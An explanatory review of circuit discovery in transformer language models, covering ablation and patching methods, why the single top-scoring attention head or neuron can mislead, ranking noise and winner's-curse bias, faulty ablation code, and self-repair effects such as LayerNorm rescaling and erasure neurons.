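# Picking the single top-scoring head or neuron in circuit discovery, and what that choice gets wrong

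## Heads, neurons, circuits and the choice of a single top scorer

Circuit discovery is the search for the parts of a trained neural network that produce a given behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms a network's weights carry out. Most of this work is on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Researchers commonly score every part of the network for its importance to the behaviour, then examine the top scorer closely. This becomes a problem when they describe that part as the mechanism, because other parts may do the same work, or start doing it once the top scorer is removed. Scoring parts one by one does not reveal either possibility.

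### The residual stream and what adds to it

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities. Each token position has a long vector of numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Layers never overwrite the stream, though a layer can cancel earlier content by adding its negative. After the last layer, a matrix converts the sum at the last position into logits. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split the logits into one contribution per part of the model, setting aside a normalisation step, so it is natural to try scoring each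 part individually.

Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. Each head computes weights over the current token and those before it, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A head "attends" to a token when its weight on that token is large. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer work in parallel and independently, so a layer with heads h₁ to hₙ turns a stream x into x + h₁(x) + … + hₙ(x).

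The other kind of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time and is made up of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a non-linear function and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and much of this research still uses, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and 36,864 neurons. A "component" is any part that a researcher can alter separately, whether a head, an MLP layer or a neuron.

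*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads. An edge is a connection by which one component reads what another has written to the residual stream. Because all components share the stream, a head in layer 2 can have an edge straight to a head in layer 9. The circuit for a behaviour is the part of the graph responsible for it, and the usual test of responsibility is to disable everything else and measure how well the remainder performs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) builds this test into its definition of a circuit as a sparse subset of components or connections that recovers a substantial share of the full model's performance, under a stated way of intervening and evaluating. By that definition, the circuit depends partly on the procedure used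 to find it.

### The indirect object task

The best-known test case comes from Wang and colleagues. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". One simple way to solve the task is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the one left over. The team generated sentences of this form from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects.

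They scored the model by logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means the model ranks the correct name higher. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name's probability averaged only 49% because other continuations compete with it too, but the logit difference does not depend on those. A component that raises both names' logits equally doesn't change the difference, so the measure separates the choice between the two names from the more general prediction that some name comes next.

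Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the common alternatives. Contributions to it are roughly additive, like contributions to the residual stream. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can rise because the correct answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, so an intervention that merely damages a confidently wrong model looks like an improvement.

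### Removing components and swapping them between runs

Researchers use ablation to find out what a component contributes. They replace its output and let the rest of the model run. There are three common replacements.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. If a head adds information about "Mary" at the end of the sentence, that information disappears, but so does any constant part of the output that later components rely on. Wang and colleagues suspected that losing this constant part was why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

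Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. Wang's team averaged over sentences containing three unrelated names, so a head's output could still carry the information that a name belongs in that position, but not which name. The average can be a value the component never produces. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that if a component's outputs lie on a circle, their mean lies at the centre, where there are no real outputs.

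Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The replacement is therefore a value the model can produce. The measured effect varies with the sentence chosen, so researchers average over many sentences.

The size of the resulting change depends on what happens downstream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow two definitions from causal inference. Write Y for the output score, Z for the component's output, z for its normal value and z′ for the replacement:

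- Total effect = Y(Z = z′, everything later recomputed) − Y(Z = z)
- Direct effect = Y(Z = z′, everything else held at its original value) − Y(Z = z)

Ablation measures a component's total effect. Passing the component's output through the model's final matrix, to see which logits it raises, approximates its direct effect. For example, a head might detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. This head has no direct effect on the next word, because it writes to the stream at "John" and the model predicts the next word from the stream at "to". Its total effect may still be large, because later heads carry the information to that position. McGrath and colleagues often found that ablation did less damage than the direct effect alone implies, because later layers make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair.

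A more controlled method uses two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt calls for the other answer, for instance by ending the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to". To test whether a component is necessary, the researcher copies its activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks. This is called noising. Denoising tests whether the component is sufficient, so the researcher copies its activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns.

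A toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows that noising and denoising can identify different components. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head and one neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head does not, because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace". Anyone who denoised each component in turn and kept only the top scorer would report the neuron and miss the head that supplied half of its input. When the components are redundant, so that either of two is enough without the other, denoising them one at a time finds both, while noising them one at a time misses both.

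### Taking the maximum

Let H be the set of components under study and s(h) the score of component h. The score might be the drop in logit difference when a researcher ablates h, its direct effect, or the attention it pays to some word. The top scorer is

h* = argmax s(h), over all h in H,

that is, the component with the largest score. Argmax selection means computing h* and then letting it stand for the whole mechanism. The literature has no established name for the practice, and the label is only a convenience taken from the mathematical operator. The computation itself is harmless. What needs evidence is the step from "this component scored highest" to "this component is how the model does it".

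The computation appears in the literature in just this bare form. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022) concerns picking the grammatically acceptable sentence out of a near-identical pair. One of its algorithms loops over every head, combined with each of two scoring rules, and keeps whichever combination has the best accuracy so far. The test for replacing the current best is strict, so if two heads tie, the one that comes up first in the loop wins. (The paper also selects ensembles of heads, by a separate search.)

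In the robotics paper *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot arm to avoid every object except the one it was reaching for, so they had to identify that object at each moment. They logged all the attention heads of the model that controls the arm over four episodes, scored each head by how much attention fell on the relevant object, and used the top scorer, head 3 in layer 12, for all their main experiments. With moving obstacles, the resulting filter brought the collision rate down to about 27%, averaged over four groups of tasks, compared with 71% for a filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start. Because they use the head as a sensor, it only has to indicate the target reliably. Explaining how the model picks its target would also require establishing whether other heads carry the same information and whether the arm's movements depend on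 this one.

Reporting only the top-scoring component hides how close the others came. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in a particle accelerator. Under zero ablation, its two most important heads, out of sixteen, scored 1.49 ± 0.05 and 1.47 ± 0.05, averaged over five training runs. The gap is smaller than the uncertainty on either score, so reporting only the top head would suggest a difference that the measurements don't establish. It would also leave out eleven other heads whose effects were distinguishable from zero. The paper instead treats the ranking as a list of candidates and goes on to test how they connect.

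Naming only the top scorer also leaves out how components interact. Each score s(h) describes one component, usually with all the others intact. If removing A alone or B alone has no effect, perhaps neither matters, or perhaps each covers for the other and removing both would destroy the behaviour. The scores are the same in either case. When B instead only passes on what A supplies, removing either one causes the same loss, and adding their scores counts that loss twice. Individual scores can't show which of these relationships holds. Testing pairs can, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads already form 10,296 pairs, and there are many more groups of three.

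The ranking also doesn't show what the model does once the top scorer, h*, is removed. Some models have backup heads, which take over a role mainly when a researcher ablates the heads that usually fill it. Scoring every component again after removing h* may therefore put one at the top that ranked low the first time.

Researchers still select the top scorer, which is sensible because studying a component closely is slow and they have to decide where to look first. A researcher reads through examples of what a head attends to, guesses at a rule, and constructs new inputs to test the guess. This is manageable for one head, but Qwen3-8B, an open model of modest size, has 1,152 (36 layers of 32 heads). *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026), which gives this count, keeps the 58 highest-ranked heads for its main diagnostic instead of one. Bayat Makou and colleagues write that the manual approach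 does not scale to the thousands of edges in even moderately sized models.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) present a tool for inspecting heads. Its typical workflow is to choose a head that is extreme on some metric, browse its attention patterns, and then work out which features produce them. They note that heads at the extremes are often doing something interpretable. This is a sound way to choose what to study, but their case studies show why the study can't stop at the first finding. One head, which earlier work had identified as computing the width of a line of text, turned out also to link the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Calling it "the line-width head" would therefore describe it poorly, even though it does take part in the line-width computation.

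A high score is a reason to examine a component, and sometimes that component does carry the behaviour more or less alone. To identify those cases, researchers need to check other scores, test the effects of removing the top scorer and of removing other high-scoring components, and repeat the search.

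## Ranking components: why different scores name different winners

The score s(h) can measure different properties of a head. Researchers mostly use four: where the head attends, how much its output adds directly to the answer's logit, how much ablating the head hurts the model's performance, and a gradient-based estimate of that ablation effect. The head that ranks first on one of these often ranks low on another. Even when the score is fixed, a bug in the code or noise in the measurements can determine which head ranks first.

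### What the four scores measure

An attention score measures how closely a head's attention matches the pattern expected of a head with a particular job. The best-known example is the induction score, which is used to find heads that continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just occurred again, an induction head attends to B and raises its logit. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give a model a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once. At each token of the second copy, they record how much attention the head pays to the token that came next in the first copy, then average these values to get a score between 0 and 1. The score depends only on attention weights, so two heads that attend identically get the same score even if they write unrelated things to the residual stream.

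Direct contribution takes account of what the head writes. Suppose a head attends to position j with weight α_j, and would write the vector w_j if it attended to that position alone. Its direct contribution from j to the logit of answer y is

φ_j = α_j (u_y · w_j),

where u_y is the row of the model's final matrix that produces y's logit. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, use this formula, which leaves out the final normalisation step and, like any direct effect, the head's influence through later components.

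An ablation score measures a head's total effect, but it requires a separate run for every head. Activation patching, the general name for noising and denoising, also requires a separate run for each head.

The gradient estimate, known as attribution patching, takes much less compute. Let M(a) be the output measure (the logit difference, say) as a function of a component's activation a, and let a + δ be the replacement activation. The true change is M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching estimates it as ∇M(a) · δ, the slope at the current activation times the distance moved. One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all components at once. But a slope only describes small changes. If M rises with slope 1 until a = 1 and is flat after that, replacing an activation of 3 with 0 lowers M by 1, but the estimate is zero because the slope at 3 is zero. *AtP* (2024) found that attribution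 patching missed some important components because attention was already saturated, as in this example, and others because positive and negative effects cancelled.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than to curvature at the component itself. They correct for it with the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. When the ratio of this term to the original estimate is near 1, the estimate may even have the wrong sign. They suggest scoring every component with a low-compute method and correcting only those with a high ratio.

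Attribution patching estimates the results of real patching with less compute, and the estimate is often good enough. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) found that the two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads on a pattern-completion task in Llama-3.1-70B. Attention scores and causal scores disagree far more than these two methods do.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

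Gema and colleagues give an example in which the answer to a question is "Yuki" and the relevant passage mentions the Eiffel Tower. Head A puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but writes almost nothing in the direction of "Yuki". Head B puts 8% of its attention there but adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". Ranking the heads by attention would therefore place A above B.

Earlier work on "retrieval heads", which fetch information from a long text, credited a head when the token it attended to most was inside the relevant passage and was also the token the model produced. This rule works when the model copies its answer but fails on NoLiMa, a test in which the model must infer the answer from the passage's meaning. The best head's average score under this rule was 0.97 on a copying test and 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues instead scored each head by its direct contribution from the passage,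 minus its contribution from an equal length of text elsewhere.

The two rankings were tested by ablating the top heads from each in Qwen3-8B and scoring how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones. The intact model scored 0.401. Ablating the top five heads by direct contribution lowered the score to 0.321, while ablating the top five from the copying test left it at 0.406. With 50 heads ablated, the score was 0.000 for the direct-contribution ranking and 0.292 for the copying ranking.

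Ablating 50 other heads that added to the same logit from outside the passage did little harm, which suggests that the result isn't just a consequence of removing heads that raise the answer's logit. But much of the method's advantage disappeared in a second control, which kept the procedure but scored heads by attention alone, without requiring the attended token to match the answer. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only ranking did better at 20 heads, lowering performance to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for direct contribution. Part of the old score's weakness was therefore that it required exact copying. Taking account of what heads write made the ranking more reliable across models, but didn't improve it on every one.

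Ranking heads by direct contribution also gives different results from ranking them by activation patching. The two top-ten lists shared two heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. A head may contribute directly but show no effect when patched alone, because parallel paths compensate. It may also work entirely through later layers and have no direct contribution. Gema and colleagues therefore treat their list as a set of heads that matter together and don't claim that each one is necessary.

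The induction score has a similar flaw. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found that early induction heads often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. When one of these middle-layer heads reaches "gleam" in a poem, it attends to the line break after "dream" because it matches the vowel sound at the end of the line. It then copies what comes next, as an ordinary induction head does. Others match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The score counts only repeats of the same token, so it ranks these heads too low even though they perform the same kind of operation.

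The choice of score matters most clearly in the dispute over what explains in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Induction heads were long the leading explanation. Yin and Steinhardt compared them with function-vector heads, which they identified by a causal score. To compute it, they scrambled the answers in a prompt's examples, inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. They then took the top 2% of heads on each score in 12 models. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

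The scores are still correlated, with function-vector heads typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. This correlation had misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared any that were also top function-vector heads, models above a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as they did from random ablations. But induction heads mattered more on an older measure of in-context learning, which compares how well a model predicts the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Part of the disagreement over which heads drive in-context learning was therefore about how to define it.

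Attending to the right place doesn't even guarantee that a head matters more than a random one. In the task used by Pinier and colleagues, a model continues patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. Some heads attend to the symbol that has occurred only once, which is also the answer in five of the eight patterns. Ablating the 800 heads that best fit this description reduced Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas ablating 800 random heads typically took it below 50%. When the team chose heads by patching, ablating 125 was enough to push accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. The random heads did not come from the same layers as the heads chosen by attention, so some of the gap between those two groups may reflect depth.

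Scores that need little compute can still do well. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, rank heads by how far their output differs from what their average attention would predict. This score takes one forward pass and no intervention, and it selected function-vector heads about as well as the causal score did, though Adler et al. could establish this only by comparing the two scores.

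### Three outcomes from one attention rule

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models of similar size (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B) on completing sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is correct. All three models succeeded 99.6% of the time. In each model, Xu ranked heads by how strongly they attended from the last position to the "32", then mean-ablated the top five together.

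In Pythia, ablating the heads picked by the attention rule lowered accuracy by 68.6 percentage points, while ablating random heads from the same layers had no effect. In this case, the rule found heads that the model's accuracy depends on.

In OLMo, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The gap between the average logits of correct and incorrect years shrank by 1.98 from about 5.0, so the heads do contribute, even though the model can answer correctly without them.

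In OLMoE, ablating the five heads lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, while ablating eight heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 6.0. Xu infers that this model builds the comparison on top of those previous-token heads. The evidence for that is thin, because the previous-token set is larger and because ablating it reduced the logit difference by slightly less than ablating the five heads did (2.21 versus 2.33).

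On another task, ranking heads by how much they attended to the right answer picked out heads that lowered accuracy. On prompts like "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in", Pythia named the right city 49% of the time. Ablating the five top-ranked heads raised this to 86.4%, and ablating any one of them also helped. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of the text, which many heads do when they have nothing else to attend to. Xu thinks their output was competing with the useful computation.

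### When the code ablates the wrong thing

Ablation scores avoid these problems only if the code ablates the head being scored. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing implementation for GPT-2 small and found that it did not.

The faulty code set 64 numbers to zero after the layer's output projection, but to ablate one head, it must set that head's 64 numbers to zero before the projection. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by the output projection matrix, which gives the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. Each of those is a weighted sum of all 768 inputs, so it contains something from every head.

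Ablating a head differs from zeroing one of the layer's outputs. For example, suppose a layer has two heads that each produce a single number, a = 2 and b = 3, and the projection outputs (a + b, a − b), which is (5, −1). Ablating the first head sets a to zero and gives (3, −3). Zeroing the first output instead gives (0, −1), which removes only part of what each head contributed.

Huang measured the effect of this error on a copying task, in which the model sees four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should produce the fourth. Over all 144 heads, the scores from the faulty and correct ablations were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists had no head in common. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no head in common. The ranking from the faulty code would have looked normal to anyone using it. Other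 studies place the ablation correctly. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), for example, zeroes the chosen heads before the projection and compares them with an equal number of random heads.

The choice of output measure can also hide effects. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so ablating a head could make it much less confident without changing its answers. On a set of addition problems it got 0%, and no ablation could lower that. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases. This also explains OLMo's greater-than result, where accuracy was near 100% and barely changed despite a large drop in the logit difference.

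Huang kept the ablation and the measure fixed, split 200 copying examples in half, chose the top five heads on one half and measured them on the other. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for sets of five random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 sets drawn for either comparison reached 0.412. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

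The next test did not support the conclusion that these are the model's copying heads. To see whether the damage was specific to copying, Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the top five and 0.011 for random heads, and 7.8% of random sets did at least as well (p = 0.078). In a larger run, with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. Three of the five heads are in the model's first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which rely on the output of a head in an earlier layer. They may well do general processing that many tasks need. DistilGPT2's top heads did pass the specificity test (p = 0.001), though addition is an odd comparison task because these models can't add.

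### Why the highest score is usually too high

Huang's split into two halves guards against a problem that affects every ranking. Suppose four heads each have a true effect of 0.2, and each measurement comes out at 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability. Each head's score is right on average. But the highest of the four is 0.3 unless all four come out low, which happens one time in 16, so on average it is

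(15/16) × 0.3 + (1/16) × 0.1 = 0.2875.

The winner appears 44% stronger than it is. Measured again on fresh data, it averages 0.2.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies it in rankings of language models, traces the idea to auctions of oil leases and notes that sorting by score selects for lucky noise as well as ability. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the case where true values and noise both follow normal distributions. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured scores, r the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, the top score is too high by

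(1 − r) σ κ.

For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, κ is about 2.6. If the true effects and the noise each have a standard deviation of 0.1, then σ is 0.14 and r is 0.5. The top head will seem about 0.37 above average, and about 0.19 of that will be luck. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard deviation of the noise, which raises r to 0.8 and reduces the part due to luck to about 0.06.

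The effects of real heads aren't normally distributed. Usually most are near zero and a few are large. If one head scores far above the rest, noise hardly affects which head ranks first, and the bias is small. The bias is larger when several heads have similar scores, which is also when calling one of them the mechanism is least justified.

Measuring the winner again on new prompts removes the selection bias from its score, provided that those prompts weren't used to choose it. A researcher who looks at the held-out result, tries a different scoring method and looks again has started to select on the held-out data too. To check whether the winner was the right choice, the researcher also has to measure the runner-up on the same prompts, because it might do better.

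### Reporting a ranking

A reader needs to know how far the top head leads the second and how certain that lead is. Resampling the prompts many times and recomputing the gap each time gives a range of gaps, which can be reported along with how often each head ranked first. This is better than reporting separate error bars for the two heads, because both were scored on the same prompts and a hard prompt may affect both. If the top head ranks first in only 55% of the resamples, the ranking is too uncertain to single it out.

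Gema and colleagues resample their trials 1,000 times and report the middle 95% of each head's scores. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, resample to test edges, whose scores also come from gradients. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, 9.1% of edges scored positive in some of ten resamples and negative in others, so the data don't show whether those edges help or hurt. They drop edges with unstable scores, but their intervals are too narrow because they divide the spread between resamples by the square root of the number of resamples. Running more resamples therefore shrinks the interval without adding any data.

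Comparisons with random heads need many draws, and the draws should come from the same layers as the chosen heads. Xu's results on continuing sequences such as the days of the week show why the layer matters. In OLMo, the top five heads were all in the first layer, and ablating them lowered accuracy by 80.5 percentage points. But ablating five other heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, so most of the damage came from disrupting the first layer, whichever heads were ablated. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, examined heads that supposedly cause socially biased answers, and found that the share of biased answers after random ablations ranged from 0.641 to 1.000. With only one random set for comparison, the chosen heads could have looked helpful or harmful depending on the draw.

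Alam's study also shows that a ranking can be stable without measuring what its name suggests. Scores from two halves of the data correlated at about 0.95. But the published method left one step of the calculation ambiguous, and the two interpretations produced lists of ten heads that shared only two. When Alam varied the prompt wording, it accounted for 64% of the variation in the score, and ablating the chosen heads did not reduce biased answers. Reports should therefore state the exact formula, prompts and output measure, and check whether the same heads rank highest when these change.

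## Removing the top component: how later layers hide the loss

Measuring a head again on new prompts removes the effect of luck on its ablation score, but the score can still be too low. When a researcher ablates a head, every later layer receives a different residual stream and may change what it writes in response. If those changes raise the correct answer's logit, the total drop in that logit is smaller than the head's contribution. The head may then rank below one that contributes less.

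Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the gap as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. The output that resample ablation substitutes usually has a direct effect near zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The ablation score of 0.2 is less than half of what the head was adding.

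If a head has a positive direct effect and the result is negative, later components did worse without the head, and the drop is larger than its direct effect. A head that works mainly through later heads has almost no direct effect to lose, so the formula can't measure how much other components compensated for its removal.

### From whole layers to single heads

McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one whole layer's output with that layer's outputs on 15 other prompts and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

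Later layers compensated for the ablation, so it did less damage than the direct effect implied. The researchers had expected at least that much damage, because later layers also lose an input. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the top token's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was also fairly predictable at those layers. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between the ablated layer's direct effect and the later response explained 92% of the variance.

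Removing a whole layer is a large change, so Rushing and Nanda tested whether removing single heads would give cleaner results. They resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B, an open model, across a million tokens of its training text. They also compared several other models, using the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial, and ablation still lowered the logit a little.

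In Pythia-410M, two heads seemed to be repaired on average, but the amount of repair varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a head that favoured the correct token raised that token's logit. Another head had a substantial direct effect, but this did not predict how far the logit would fall when the head was removed. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation score by a constant.

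### Rescaling the residual stream

Some self-repair comes from LayerNorm and needs no response from later heads or neurons. Before the final matrix, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, which lowers S and increases the effect of everything left in the stream on the model's output.

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of the effect for a head whose output goes straight to the end of the model. Let r be the final stream and u the direction that the final matrix reads for the correct token, so that the logit is (r · u)/S. Ablation changes the head's output by Δh and the scale from S to S′:

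new logit = (r · u)/S′ + (Δh · u)/S′.

The first term equals (S/S′) × logit. At the original scale, the change in the head's direct effect is ΔDE = (Δh · u)/S, so the second term equals (S/S′) × ΔDE. Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

For example, if the logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, and a head loses its entire direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Without rescaling, it would change by −0.5. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half the loss, although no other component has changed its output.

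Rescaling matters less for a logit difference, because it multiplies the logits of both answers by the same ratio. The formula still applies, with the difference between the two logits in place of the single logit. At GPT-2 small's mean logit difference of 3.56 on the indirect object task, a ratio of 1.02 adds back only 0.07. Rescaling alone can't change which of the two names has the higher logit.

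A head that strongly supports the correct token often writes in the same direction as other components, so removing it tends to shrink the stream, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to restore the length. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They treat the figure as a rough guide because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme ratios from dominating. The average could reflect a 30% offset on every token, or a complete offset on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. They also give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the earlier example, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15 logits, while 30% of the self-repair is 0.09.

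Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed this source of error by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work with a fixed scale, which made their predictions slightly worse. In the original GPT-2 small, the usual estimate of a head's direct effect, which ignores changes in the scale S, missed the true value by 49% of the average effect. In the version without LayerNorm, the error was zero. When a researcher zero-ablates a head, the 49% error is the rescaling term, so the "direct effect" in the self-repair formula is an approximation.

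A related effect occurs inside attention heads, where the softmax function makes the attention weights sum to one. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If a researcher removes the score behind the first weight, softmax moves that weight to the second position and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if the researcher removes both scores. Earlier components that helped produce either score will therefore look unimportant.

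Gradient-based scores have the same flaw because the gain from attending more to one position cancels the loss from attending less to the other. When computing gradients, Edin and colleagues flatten the softmax to correct for this and hold the LayerNorm scale fixed.

### Erasure neurons

Ablating a component can also remove a later component's opposition to it. Suppose head P adds 1 to the correct logit, and a later neuron N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Ablating P also removes N's −0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call N's normal behaviour erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

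Later work identified individual neurons behind the late-MLP response that McGrath and colleagues had found. When a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M was ablated, the neuron that repaired the most usually had a negative direct effect beforehand and a less negative one afterwards. A few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the top neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Many other neurons changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out.

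Erasure and backup can produce the same ablation score. In the example above, P and N together add 0.3 in the intact model, so a score of 0.3 is a fair measure of what the model loses without P. Suppose instead that N adds 0.7 when P is missing and nothing otherwise. The score is again 0.3, but P supplies the full 1 in the intact model. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by checking N's direct effect before the ablation, because it is negative for erasure and near zero for backup.

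Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent backup is opposition that was already there. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The team gradually moved these neurons from their normal values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much later units contributed to the verdict at each step.

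If λ is +1 at the normal value and −1 at the opposite one, the contribution of a later unit r was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is the strength of the connection. A unit with negative γ opposes the core signal, so its contribution rises as the signal weakens. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after a loss would instead stay flat and then bend upwards. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others with R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Of the 81 later units studied, 52 opposed the core neurons, 16 reinforced them and 13 showed no reliable connection.

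Ahmad and colleagues selected units that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so these proportions may not hold for other units. They also acknowledge that there could still be components that are normally inactive and work only under ablation. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were opponents.

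### Opposition between adjacent layers

Layers often write in partly opposing directions even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern.

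To check that one layer was responding to the other, the team scaled the first layer's contribution up and down. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer often compensated by writing in the missing direction itself. The response also varied by direction. The next layer subtracted about one unit for every unit added in some directions, but reinforced others.

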